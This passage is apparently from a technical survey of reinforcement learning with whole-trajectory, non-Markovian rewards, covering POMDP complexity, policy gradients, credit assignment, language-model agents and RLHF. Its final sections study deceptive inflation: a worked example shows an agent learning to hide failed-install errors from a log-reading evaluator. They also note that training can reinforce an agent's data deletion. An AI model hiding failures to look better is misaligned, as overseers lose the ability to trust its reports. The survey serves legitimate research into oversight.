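In one of the five, an obstacle is in one of two corners, and both corners offer rewards. The robot's sensor detects the obstacle with probability 0.9 near the first corner but only 0.1 near the second, which has the larger reward. The robot usually passed near the first corner to find out where the obstacle was, then went to the second if it was safe. In a few runs it ignored the constraint and just collected reward. This happened because the policy is chosen at random from a set that includes some from rounds in which λ had fallen too low. The constraint holds on average over runs, which may be unacceptable to someone who needs it to hold in every run.

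### How hard the problem is

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that computing an agent's best policy takes polynomial time if the agent sees the full state, but is PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of the state and the run has a fixed length. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than the NP-complete problems. Even unlimited computation in advance would probably not give the agent a quick way to look up its next action.

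When the agent receives no observations, the problem is only NP-complete. A policy is then a single list of actions, whereas an agent with observations may need a different action for each of exponentially many histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that requiring the policy to be small also makes the problem easier, though it is still thought to be harder than NP-complete problems.

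These results assume that the model lists every state and that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether any policy succeeds with more than a given probability.

One difficulty with unlimited time is that a best policy may not exist. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives an example in which an agent waits for a hidden change that happens with probability 1/2 at each step, and then has to act. If it acts before the change, it gets nothing. Waiting n steps succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, so waiting one more step always improves the chance of success, and no policy is best.

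Discounting makes approximation possible, even though the exact question remains undecidable. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so a planner can ignore them. Without discounting, no such cutoff exists in general, but a planner can still compute guaranteed lower bounds. Bork and colleagues explore beliefs up to some point and use the value of a simple policy for the rest. Their program handled models with tens of thousands of states, and its bounds were mostly within 10 per cent of the true value.

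Better sensors can remove some of the difficulty. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) describes an agent that starts at a random place on a 3 × 3 grid. With two well-placed sensors, it reaches the goal in 2.25 steps on average, as fast as if it could see everything. But choosing sensors to meet a target is undecidable in general, and NP-complete if the agent must act on its latest observation alone, without randomness.

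### Goals on infinite sequences

For an endless patrol, we ask whether some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, or with a probability above some lower threshold. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, worked out which of these questions an algorithm can answer. EXPTIME-complete problems are solvable, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the input.

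| Goal | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite memory | Probability above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit the depot infinitely often | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| from some point on, the hold is always cold | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

Chatterjee and colleagues point out that any real controller has finite memory, so the middle column is the relevant one in practice. But the memory may be large. For a goal like these two in a model with four states, their bound is 2^24, or about 17 million, memory states. The problems in the last column are undecidable whether or not memory is limited.

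Some environments are easier because they occasionally reveal the state. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give exact algorithms for the probability-1 question in two classes of such environments. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, assume that every state the agent visits has some chance of being announced, and prove that one can then approximate the best probability of success to any accuracy in exponential time. For a goal with memory, the condition has to hold in the product POMDP. A thermometer that is occasionally perfect reveals the truck's current temperature but not whether the hold was hot last week. A label that darkens in heat would reveal that past heat if the controller could read it.

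The reward that Bouton and colleagues used also has an error that affects infinite goals. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching any state from which an agent with full sight could satisfy the formula with certainty. An agent with partial sight may fail from these states, because two of them can look the same but require different actions. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives a small example in which a solver using this reward returned a success probability of 1 and a policy that never succeeded. The error does not affect goals that the agent can complete once and for all, such as bringing a rock to an exit.

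Zhou and colleagues look instead for sets of states from which a single policy based only on the agent's observations is certain to succeed. The reward is the probability the agent assigns to being in such a set. If several sets need different policies, the reward counts only the most probable one. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success, which was 0.8 in the small example.

Zhou and colleagues combined the reward with a version of POMCP and tested it on models with up to 43,200 product states. The largest took about six minutes, but the resulting policies were not always good. On a 50 × 50 grid, the policy for reaching a goal repeatedly while avoiding traps succeeded with probability 0.53. The policy for reaching the same goal just once succeeded with probability 0.33, although the first policy would have done better at this easier task too. They attribute the gap to the easier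 task's machine having three states instead of two, which gave the planner a larger product to search.

### The share due to the reward

If the agent sees the full state, a reward machine adds little difficulty. *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) notes that standard planning on the product takes time polynomial in the number of pairs.

Even when the environment's state is hidden, the agent can know the machine state if the observations reveal every event. It then needs a belief only over the hidden states, with a separate set of alpha vectors for each machine state. SARSOP can take advantage of this.

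Computing the best behaviour is harder when the machine's state is hidden too. The truck's hidden temperature and the memory in its reward are each easy to handle alone. Together they increase the number of possible beliefs after each reading from two to infinitely many, although the truck's simple threshold keeps the problem solvable.

All of this assumes that the designer has listed the machine's states. A short formula can describe a very large machine, and *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that a sufficiently compact description can by itself rule out polynomial-time planning.

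In the extreme case, a trajectory reward R has no compact machine. If R is quick to compute, planning for runs of limited length is still no harder than PSPACE-complete, because a program can go through the histories one at a time, adding up R over the trajectories that fit each one, and reuse the same memory. Such a reward can make planning this hard even when the agent sees the full state. Suppose the agent alternately chooses a bit and watches a coin toss, and R is 1 if the finished sequence makes a given logical formula true. Deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete.

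The computation quickly becomes infeasible as runs get longer. With 10 hidden states, 4 actions and 5 possible observations, a run of 20 steps has 20^20, or about 10^26, possible histories. For each one, the planner must average R over up to 10^20 sequences of hidden states.

If R follows no rule, planning is impractical even in a trivial environment. Suppose there are four possible actions at each step, and R is 1 for a single sequence of 20 actions and 0 for every other. There are 4^20, or about a trillion, sequences, and a planner that can only look up the score of one at a time has to try half of them on average. POMCP can run on this problem, since it needs only a score for each simulated run, but every wrong sequence scores 0, however close it is to the right one, so the scores can't guide the search.

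## Learning by trial and error from one score per attempt

An agent without a model of its environment cannot plan, but it can make an attempt, receive a score, adjust its policy and try again. With a trajectory reward R, the score is a single number for the whole attempt.

### The policy gradient

Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network that takes the history as input. The aim is to change θ in the direction that raises the agent's expected score J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J.

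Recall that the probability of a run is a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy:

P(run | θ) = [environment's factors] · π(a_1 | h_1) π(a_2 | h_2) … π(a_T | h_T)

J is the sum of P(run | θ) R(τ) over all runs, and only P depends on θ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇J = Σ P(run | θ) R(τ) ∇log P(run | θ)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's factors do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

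∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t) ]

where E is the average over runs. To estimate this, the agent makes some attempts, multiplies each one's score by the sum of the gradients for its actions, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The formula holds for any trajectory reward because its derivation never splits R into steps. The derivation also doesn't assume that the next state depends only on the current one. The agent doesn't need a model, a belief state or a formula for R. For the vaccine truck, staff only need to read the heat labels on arrival and report a score. Replacing R(τ) with its average given the history, R̄(h), would give the same gradient with less noise, but computing R̄ requires a model.

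Q-learning, another standard method, does rely on the Markov property. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a')

The second term represents the rewards from s' onwards, which is correct only if those rewards do not depend on anything before s'. Subramani and colleagues add that Q-learning's convergence guarantee covers only finite sets of states and actions.

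The two-clinic task shows the difference. The truck scores 1 if it leaves different doses at the two clinics and 0 if it leaves the same. Suppose the agent knows which clinic it is at but does not remember what it left at the first. For Q-learning, the value of leaving child doses at the second clinic is then the share of recent trips on which it left adult doses at the first. This share changes as the agent learns, so Q has no fixed value to converge to. The policy gradient has no such difficulty. If p and q are the probabilities of leaving adult doses at the first and second clinic, the expected score is

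J = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and its slope in q is 1 − 2p. With p = 0.6 the slope is −0.2, so the agent shifts towards child doses at the second clinic. That in turn makes adult doses better at the first, and the agent ends up leaving adult doses and then child doses every time. If p and q both start at exactly 0.5, the slopes are zero, and only the randomness of the estimates gets the agent moving.

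Q-learning works again if the state includes the missing memory, such as the state of a reward machine. Some policy-gradient methods also depend on memory. PPO, for example, usually replaces part of the observed outcome with a learned value estimate, which is reliable only if the network retains the relevant history.

### The cost of sharing one number

The policy gradient weights every action in an attempt by the same score, whether or not the action helped, so its estimates are noisy. Suppose a controller makes 101 independent yes-or-no decisions on a trip and afterwards learns only how many were right. Each decision has its own parameter θ and is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start every θ is 0, so the controller is guessing.

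The term ∇log π is then +0.5 for a right decision and −0.5 for a wrong one, and the true slope for each parameter is 0.25. An estimate from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 25, a hundred times the true slope. Subtracting the average score of 50.5 before multiplying reduces the standard deviation to 2.5. This baseline does not change the average estimate, because the terms ∇log π average to zero. Even with the baseline, it takes about 400 trips to reduce the standard error to half the true slope. If the controller learned after each decision whether it had been right, one trip would give exactly 0.25 for every parameter.

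With per-step rewards, the agent can also ignore the rewards that came before an action when it judges that action, because the action cannot have affected them. Trajectory rewards generally do not allow this.

All-or-nothing scores make learning even harder. If the controller scores 1 only when every decision is right and 0 otherwise, 20 guesses in a row succeed about once in a million attempts. A good starting policy helps, but success can still be rare. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, point out that an agent that makes 80 per cent of its decisions correctly may complete a task of T steps with a probability of only 0.8^T, depending on how well it recovers from mistakes. For 20 steps, that is about 1 per cent.

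### How many attempts are enough

Subramani and colleagues call arbitrary functions of trajectories "generally intractable to optimise". Theorists have therefore looked for assumptions under which an agent can learn from a reasonable number of scored attempts.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that learns only whether each attempt was a success. They assume that a list of d known features φ(τ) describes each trajectory, and that the probability of success is

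1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ(τ)))

where the agent does not know the weights w. Because the features can describe the whole trajectory, the reward can be non-Markovian, and the best policy may need to remember the past. Earlier work by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor had assumed that the score was a sum of per-step rewards plus noise.

The agent estimates the weights and the transition probabilities from its past attempts. It then chooses the policy that would be best if everything still uncertain turned out favourably, which makes it explore. Chatterji and colleagues prove that its total regret over N attempts grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

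Finding that policy may take too much computation. A second algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it assumes that the features are sums over steps and that the agent can explore every direction in feature space. Its regret grows like N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many attempts. The reward is still non-Markovian, because the logistic function applied to the sum is nonlinear.

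The bound applies only when the agent sees the full state, there are finitely many states and actions, and the features are known. An agent with a noisy sensor could treat each history as a state, but the bound grows with the number of states, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the attempt. Giving every trajectory its own feature would cover any rule, but d would then equal the number of trajectories, which is enormous, and the bound grows faster than d³. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, and clear-cut rules such as "never hot" need large weights.

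Later work replaces the known features with a class of candidate reward functions, but assumes again that the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best expected score after about

C d H³ / ε²

attempts, where H is the number of steps, d now measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and C is small if a single set of data can cover the situations that different policies lead to. This is only about H times as many as a comparable method needs with per-step rewards. But they also construct a two-step task in which the gap is enormous. With per-step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the total, the number grows exponentially in d, even though the agent knows the transition probabilities.

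Other results concern agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that about H⁴/ε² attempts are both necessary and sufficient when each attempt has one noisy total and the data cover the best policy well. The known lower bound with per-step rewards is H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes purely from compressing H numbers into one. Their hard example has a single state at each step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the agent has nothing to learn about except the rewards. (Each step's reward can be as large as 1 here, whereas Chen and colleagues scale the total to at most 1, so the exponents of H in the two papers are not directly comparable.)

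Ren and Xie then drop the assumption that the score is a sum. If an attempt has H steps and scores 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need data from at least 2^(H−2) attempts to get within 1/8 of the best expected score, or about 270 million attempts for 30 steps. The problem is like opening a combination lock that gives no sign until every digit is right, and it would be easy if each step had its own score.

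"The hold was never hot" is this kind of all-or-nothing goal, but it may still be learnable. The lower bound applies when successes are extremely rare in the data. If each of 20 steps goes right with probability 0.99, about 82 per cent of attempts succeed, and failures are frequent enough to learn from. Ren and Xie give polynomial bounds for scores that let the learner recover the step rewards accurately enough, provided it knows the rule that combines them.

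### Dividing the score among the steps

Because per-step scores are much more informative, one remedy is to turn the final score into step rewards. *RUDDER* (2018) trained an LSTM to predict the final score at every step of an attempt and used the changes in the prediction as step rewards, so an action that raises the predicted score gets credit immediately.

The new rewards leave the best policy unchanged if, for every policy, their expected total equals the old expected score plus the same constant. Let g(h) be the predicted score after history h. If each step's reward is the change in g, the rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first. Adding the remaining error, R(τ) minus the last prediction, to the final reward makes the total R(τ) minus the first prediction. If the first prediction is made before the attempt begins, it is the same for every policy, so even a bad predictor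 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Without the added error term, the agent maximises the predictor's last estimate instead of the score.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse an even simpler method. It uses least squares to fit step rewards r̂(s, a) whose sums approximate the recorded scores, then passes these rewards to any standard learning algorithm. Jia and colleagues prove that the data need good coverage only of individual state-action pairs, rather than of whole trajectories, of which there are exponentially many. Learning from final scores is then no harder than learning from step scores, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

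Their proof assumes that the score is a sum of per-step rewards, which is not true in the two-clinic task. If the data contain all four plans equally often, neither kind of dose is better on average at either clinic, so the best fit predicts 0.5 for every plan and the fitted rewards don't distinguish plans that meet the goal from plans that don't.

When the agent explores for itself, fitting a reward model separately and then planning with it can also go wrong. Chen and colleagues show that the agent may get trapped in a region where its attempts never reveal the model's mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the values together.

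Developers of language models often reward each step according to the chance of eventual success. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final score if the agent takes action a at s and then follows a reference policy, and let V(s) be the expected final score from s under that policy. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is a valid step reward for any reference policy, whereas using Q itself can lead to a worse policy.

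Suppose a programming agent can either write a quick patch, which passes the tests 80 per cent of the time, or rewrite the module. The reference policy finishes the rewrite correctly only 20 per cent of the time, but a better policy would always do so. Each route takes two steps, and the table shows the total reward when the agent makes the best choice at the second step.

| Route | True expected score | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
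|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 − V |
| Rewrite | 1 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | (0.2 − V) + 0.8 = 1 − V |

Here V is the reference policy's expected score at the start. The sum of Q favours the patch because it counts the reference policy's poor prospects at the first step as a loss and never offsets it. The advantages include an offsetting gain of 0.8 at the second step.

Researchers can also leave the reward unchanged and give the network a second thing to learn. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 60 grid tasks with a single reward at the end of up to 243 steps. The agents saw only a small area in front of them and were not told the goal or the rules. In one version, the network also had to predict a short description of the agent's situation, including its position, goal and subgoal,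 what it was carrying, and whether its last action had helped.

When the goal object was already on the grid, standard PPO and the new version both did well. When the agent first had to make the object, the new version did better on every task, and PPO failed completely on some. Both did poorly when the agent had to make an object and place it beside another, and both failed when an intermediate step required lining up two objects. Predicting only the goal and subgoal barely helped in the tasks where Nasir and colleagues tested it, while predicting only the position and the effect of the last action worked well. The correct descriptions came from the simulator, so the method needs access to the hidden state during training.

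### Goals with no deadline

The results so far concern attempts of fixed length with an unknown reward. A temporal-logic goal such as "eventually reach the depot" can be hard to learn to achieve even if the agent knows the goal and sees the full state.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an agent can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that its policy is within ε of the best. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the number of states and the number of actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that this is possible only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "The hold is cold for the next 100 hours" meets this condition, but "eventually" and "always" goals in general do not.

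Their simplest example has two possible environments. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p at each step, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the actions are swapped. The right action eventually succeeds with certainty, and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the starting state, it can only guess which action is right. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

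log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 160 for p = 0.01 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The agent does not know p, so no finite number is safe. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on this example and found that they did need more samples as p fell.

Discounting avoids the problem by giving later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, even the right action has a value of only about 0.0001 when p is one in a million, so the wrong choice loses almost nothing. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this by showing that an agent can learn, with a PAC guarantee, any objective that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run.

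Guarantees are also possible if the agent knows something about its environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives the agent the recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run takes to reach the set of states it will visit forever and visit each of them twice. The agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to success, so it keeps exploring until it has measured the transitions that matter. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time.

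An agent that knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability can calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time, but the limit may be too large to be useful. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, Perez and colleagues' formula gives about 600 billion steps.

Other methods guarantee the best policy only in the limit as certain settings approach extreme values. Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that it is unclear how to choose those settings in practice.

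### Language-model agents

The largest current use of whole-attempt scores is in training language models to work as agents. These agents run commands, edit files and read web pages, and receive a score at the end. Zainullina and colleagues describe a software-engineering agent as a POMDP. The hidden state is the computer's full state, including files the agent has not opened and background processes. The actions are commands, and the observations are their output. The agent chooses each command based on the history of commands and outputs. The reward is 0 until the end, when a verifier gives 1 if the agent has solved the problem and 0 if not.

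If the verifier only runs tests on the final files, the score is a per-step reward on the hidden state. It arrives late, but it does not depend on how the files were produced. The computer's owner may also want things that do depend on how the files were produced.

| Condition | What the scorer has to check | Can the agent tell from its history? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass at the end | the final files | only partly, if the scoring tests differ from those it can run |
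| No data was deleted on the way | every earlier state, or a log of deletions | not always, since a script can delete files without printing anything |
| The agent asked permission first | the order of messages and commands | yes |

An agent that deletes a folder and later restores it from a backup can leave the same files as one that never touched it. Any score based only on the final files would then be the same for both. Adding a log of deletions to the state would make the condition Markovian again. The permission rule needs one bit of memory to record whether the user has agreed.

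The policy gradient can handle all three conditions because it needs only the final score. A common baseline for language-model agents is the average score of several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two pass the tests, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes every command in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every command in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If one of the successful attempts deleted a folder and restored it, training reinforces the deletion too.

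If the score also requires that nothing was deleted, the attempt that fixed the bug but deleted something scores 0, and the average falls to 0.125. Training then discourages all of that attempt's commands, including the ones that fixed the bug. It takes many attempts to show which command lowered the score. With a log, the designer can penalise that command directly. If the attempt had a 60 per cent chance of success before the deletion, the deletion changes its expected score by −0.6, and the designer can use this as the step reward for the deleting command.

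Neither method helps with violations that never occur in training. If the agent deletes data once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 training attempts contain no example. This is a practical case of the difficulty that Yang and colleagues identified.

Zainullina and colleagues trained an agent using one score per attempt, starting from the language model Qwen2.5-72B. The agent attempted 6,500 programming problems from 2,500 public code repositories. They then trained it to imitate a selection of its successful attempts and repeated the process. This resembles a policy gradient with scores of 0 and 1, since failed attempts contribute nothing to the agent's training. They used the resulting 80,000 attempts, both successful and failed, to train a second model, the critic, to estimate the chance of success after any command.

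The agent used the critic in two ways. To choose a command, it proposed several and ran the one with the highest estimate. To choose a solution, it made several complete attempts and submitted the one the critic rated highest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, out of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems.

| Method | Agent based on Qwen | Agent based on GPT-4o |
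|---|---|---|
| No critic | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Choosing each command | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Choosing among 5 attempts | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Choosing among 10 attempts | 37.6 | – |
| Choosing each command, then among 5 attempts | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Choosing each command, then among 10 attempts | 44.1 | – |

Choosing each command from a few candidates helped the Qwen-based agent as much as choosing among five complete attempts. It was also cheaper, because most of the cost of running such an agent comes from reading its long history, and writing a few extra commands adds little. The two methods worked better together than alone. On the full benchmark, the combination solved 40.8 per cent of problems, a record at the time for models with downloadable weights.

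The comparison covers ways of using a trained agent, so it does not show which kind of score is better for training. It does show that whole-attempt scores can produce useful step-level estimates, since the critic's training data had no human ratings of individual commands. During training, step rewards can help a great deal or do harm depending on what they reward, as the invisible-path task described earlier showed.

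A more direct way to estimate the value of a command would be to restart the agent many times from the same point and count its successes. Zainullina and colleagues explain that this is difficult for software agents because saving and restoring a running computer environment is unreliable, and repeating all the earlier commands is slow and may lead to a different state. The critic avoids restarts, but its estimates are for an agent that carries on as it did in the recorded attempts. An agent that always picks the command with the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose the quick patch over the rewrite, even if it has since become good enough to finish the rewrite.

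## Getting the reward from human judgements, language and video

The software agents had a verifier that scored each attempt by running tests. For many tasks nobody can write such a program, but people can judge how good an attempt was, or which of two was better. A designer can fit a reward function to these judgements and train the agent on it. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard part of training chat assistants.

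### Scores, comparisons and the usual assumption

If evaluators give each trajectory τ a score y, the designer looks for a function G that comes as close as possible to their scores, usually by minimising

Σ [y − G(τ)]²

RLHF usually asks for comparisons instead. In the standard model, an evaluator prefers τ to τ' with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β [G(τ) − G(τ')]))

where β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1, an evaluator picks a trajectory that is better by 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95 per cent of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in G. Unlimited comparisons would therefore reveal G up to an added constant, which has no effect on the best policy.

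This argument works for any trajectory reward, but nobody can collect judgements on every trajectory. Designers therefore nearly always assume that G is a sum of step scores r(s, a). They can then learn from far fewer judgements, and the agent gets a reward at every step. The assumption also means that the evaluator judges each step without regard to earlier steps. In the task with two clinics, every plan got the same rating from step scores fitted this way.

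### Evaluators who remember earlier steps

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop this assumption. They give the evaluator a memory m, which changes at each step and affects the next score:

G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), where m_{t+1} = δ(m_t, s_t, a_t)

This resembles a reward machine, but the memory is a list of real numbers, and the designer has to learn both δ and R. The memory can represent something in the world that the state leaves out, such as whether the agent has a key. It can also represent the evaluator's psychology. For example, people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end rather than by adding up its moments.

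The learner sees only the total reward for each trajectory. Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of multiple instance learning, where each label belongs to a bag of items and the learner must work out what each item contributed. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps, in order.

They compared a network without memory with three designs based on an LSTM. The simplest predicts the total reward from the final memory, and the change in its prediction from one step to the next serves as the step reward, much as in *RUDDER*. The second predicts each step's reward from the memory and adds up the predictions. The third does the same but also feeds the latest state and action directly into the prediction, so the memory has to store only the past.

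In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a plane to reach a treasure zone, and the state includes only its position. The fifth is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted totals. These errors can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Task | What the reward depends on | No memory | Total from final memory | Step rewards from memory and latest step |
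|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | the treasure costs 1 per step until step 50, then pays 1 | 130.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Moving | the treasure zone slides from side to side | 22.2 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Key | the treasure pays only if the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Charger | the treasure pays more the longer the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | after 50 steps on the pad, the lander must take off and hover | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

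Predicting the total well did not guarantee good step rewards. In the Timer task, the simplest LSTM's step rewards had an error of about 102, compared with 0.07 for the last design and 0.22 for the network without memory.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, adding the learned memory to each agent's observation. This makes the reward Markovian again, just as adding the machine state does. Agents using the last design did best. In the Timer and Lunar Lander tasks they beat agents that had the true rewards and the true memory, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use. They were also the only agents with learned rewards that reliably learned to hover. Agents that had the true rewards but no memory did badly.

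These results come from favourable conditions. Programs, not people, supplied the scores, and each score was an exact total. The designers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough memory for every task. To test the effect of wrong scores, they swapped scores between trajectories. On every measure but one, the last design with fewer than 30 per cent of its scores wrong still did better than the network without memory did with correct scores.

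Kausik, Mutti and colleagues have since developed a theory of comparison feedback from evaluators who have an unobserved internal state, such as a mood, that changes over time. Other recent work deals with evaluators who don't see, or don't understand, everything the agent did.

### Evaluators who see only part of the run

In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

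Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for an agent that sees the full state and an evaluator who does not. (In the truck example, the clinic's staff knew more than the controller.) After observations o, the evaluator gives each trajectory τ a probability B(τ | o) and judges the run by its expected return,

Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ)

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's judgement of how a run looks as a judgement of what really happened. As a result, if the state always determines the observation, the agent learns to maximise how good its runs look to the evaluator.

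In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10. A failed attempt costs 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure. Such a log therefore looks worth

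0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2

whichever of the two happened.

| After installing the driver | True expected return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The agent learns to hide errors. An open failure is worth −4, but a hidden one looks worth only −2 because the evaluator thinks the agent may have stopped. Hiding errors looks best until the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6.

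More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9. The evaluator then values stopping at −4.4, because stopping looks like a hidden failure. It values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, which is the true value. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it is not hiding anything.

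Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in the table deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the evaluator overestimates that policy more than it overestimates the best policy, and the policy looks better than the best one as a result. The definition does not require intent. They call the needless attempt overjustification. A policy shows this if the evaluator underestimates it less than it underestimates the best policy, but its true return is lower. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two if the state determines the observations, the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best.

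The evaluator's score resembles R̄(h), the expected reward given the agent's history, but the history includes the agent's actions and the log does not. The correct score for a log therefore depends on the agent's policy. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, a log that mentions only the driver means the CUDA attempt failed, and the evaluator's suspicion should be 1. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly. But training keeps changing the policy, and few evaluators could track those changes.

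### What the feedback leaves undetermined

Even if the designer knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each log, the feedback may not determine the reward. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether the agent was set to log errors or hide them. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the designer can learn only their average value from the feedback. If that average is 10, both cases could be worth 10, or success with logging could be worth 0 and success with hiding 20. With the second pair of values, hiding errors would be worth 8 overall and logging them −1.5.

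Two return functions produce the same feedback if their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, which rules out some of these differences. In their other example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for it, and by default logs only errors. Silence after the Python message can mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent stopped. A trajectory reward could raise the return of one outcome and lower that of the other without changing the feedback. No sum of step rewards can do this without changing the value of some other log, so here the feedback determines the return.

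The usual assumption has an advantage that Early and colleagues give up. If G can be any trajectory reward, the evaluator needs at least as many different observation sequences as there are trajectories, because it cannot determine separate values for two trajectories that always look the same.

Lang and colleagues also tested learning that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, using a simulated evaluator and two versions of each example. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the reward. They prove that when the feedback does determine the return, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

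### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that evaluators think in terms of a limited number of features. Each trajectory has some amount f_i(τ) of feature i, the evaluator gives the feature a weight w_i, and the return is

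G(τ) = Σ w_i f_i(τ)

The evaluator's judgement uses the same weights but replaces f_i(τ) with b_i(o), the amount of feature i that the evaluator believes was present. Features can describe the whole run, such as whether the hold was ever hot, so the return can be non-Markovian.

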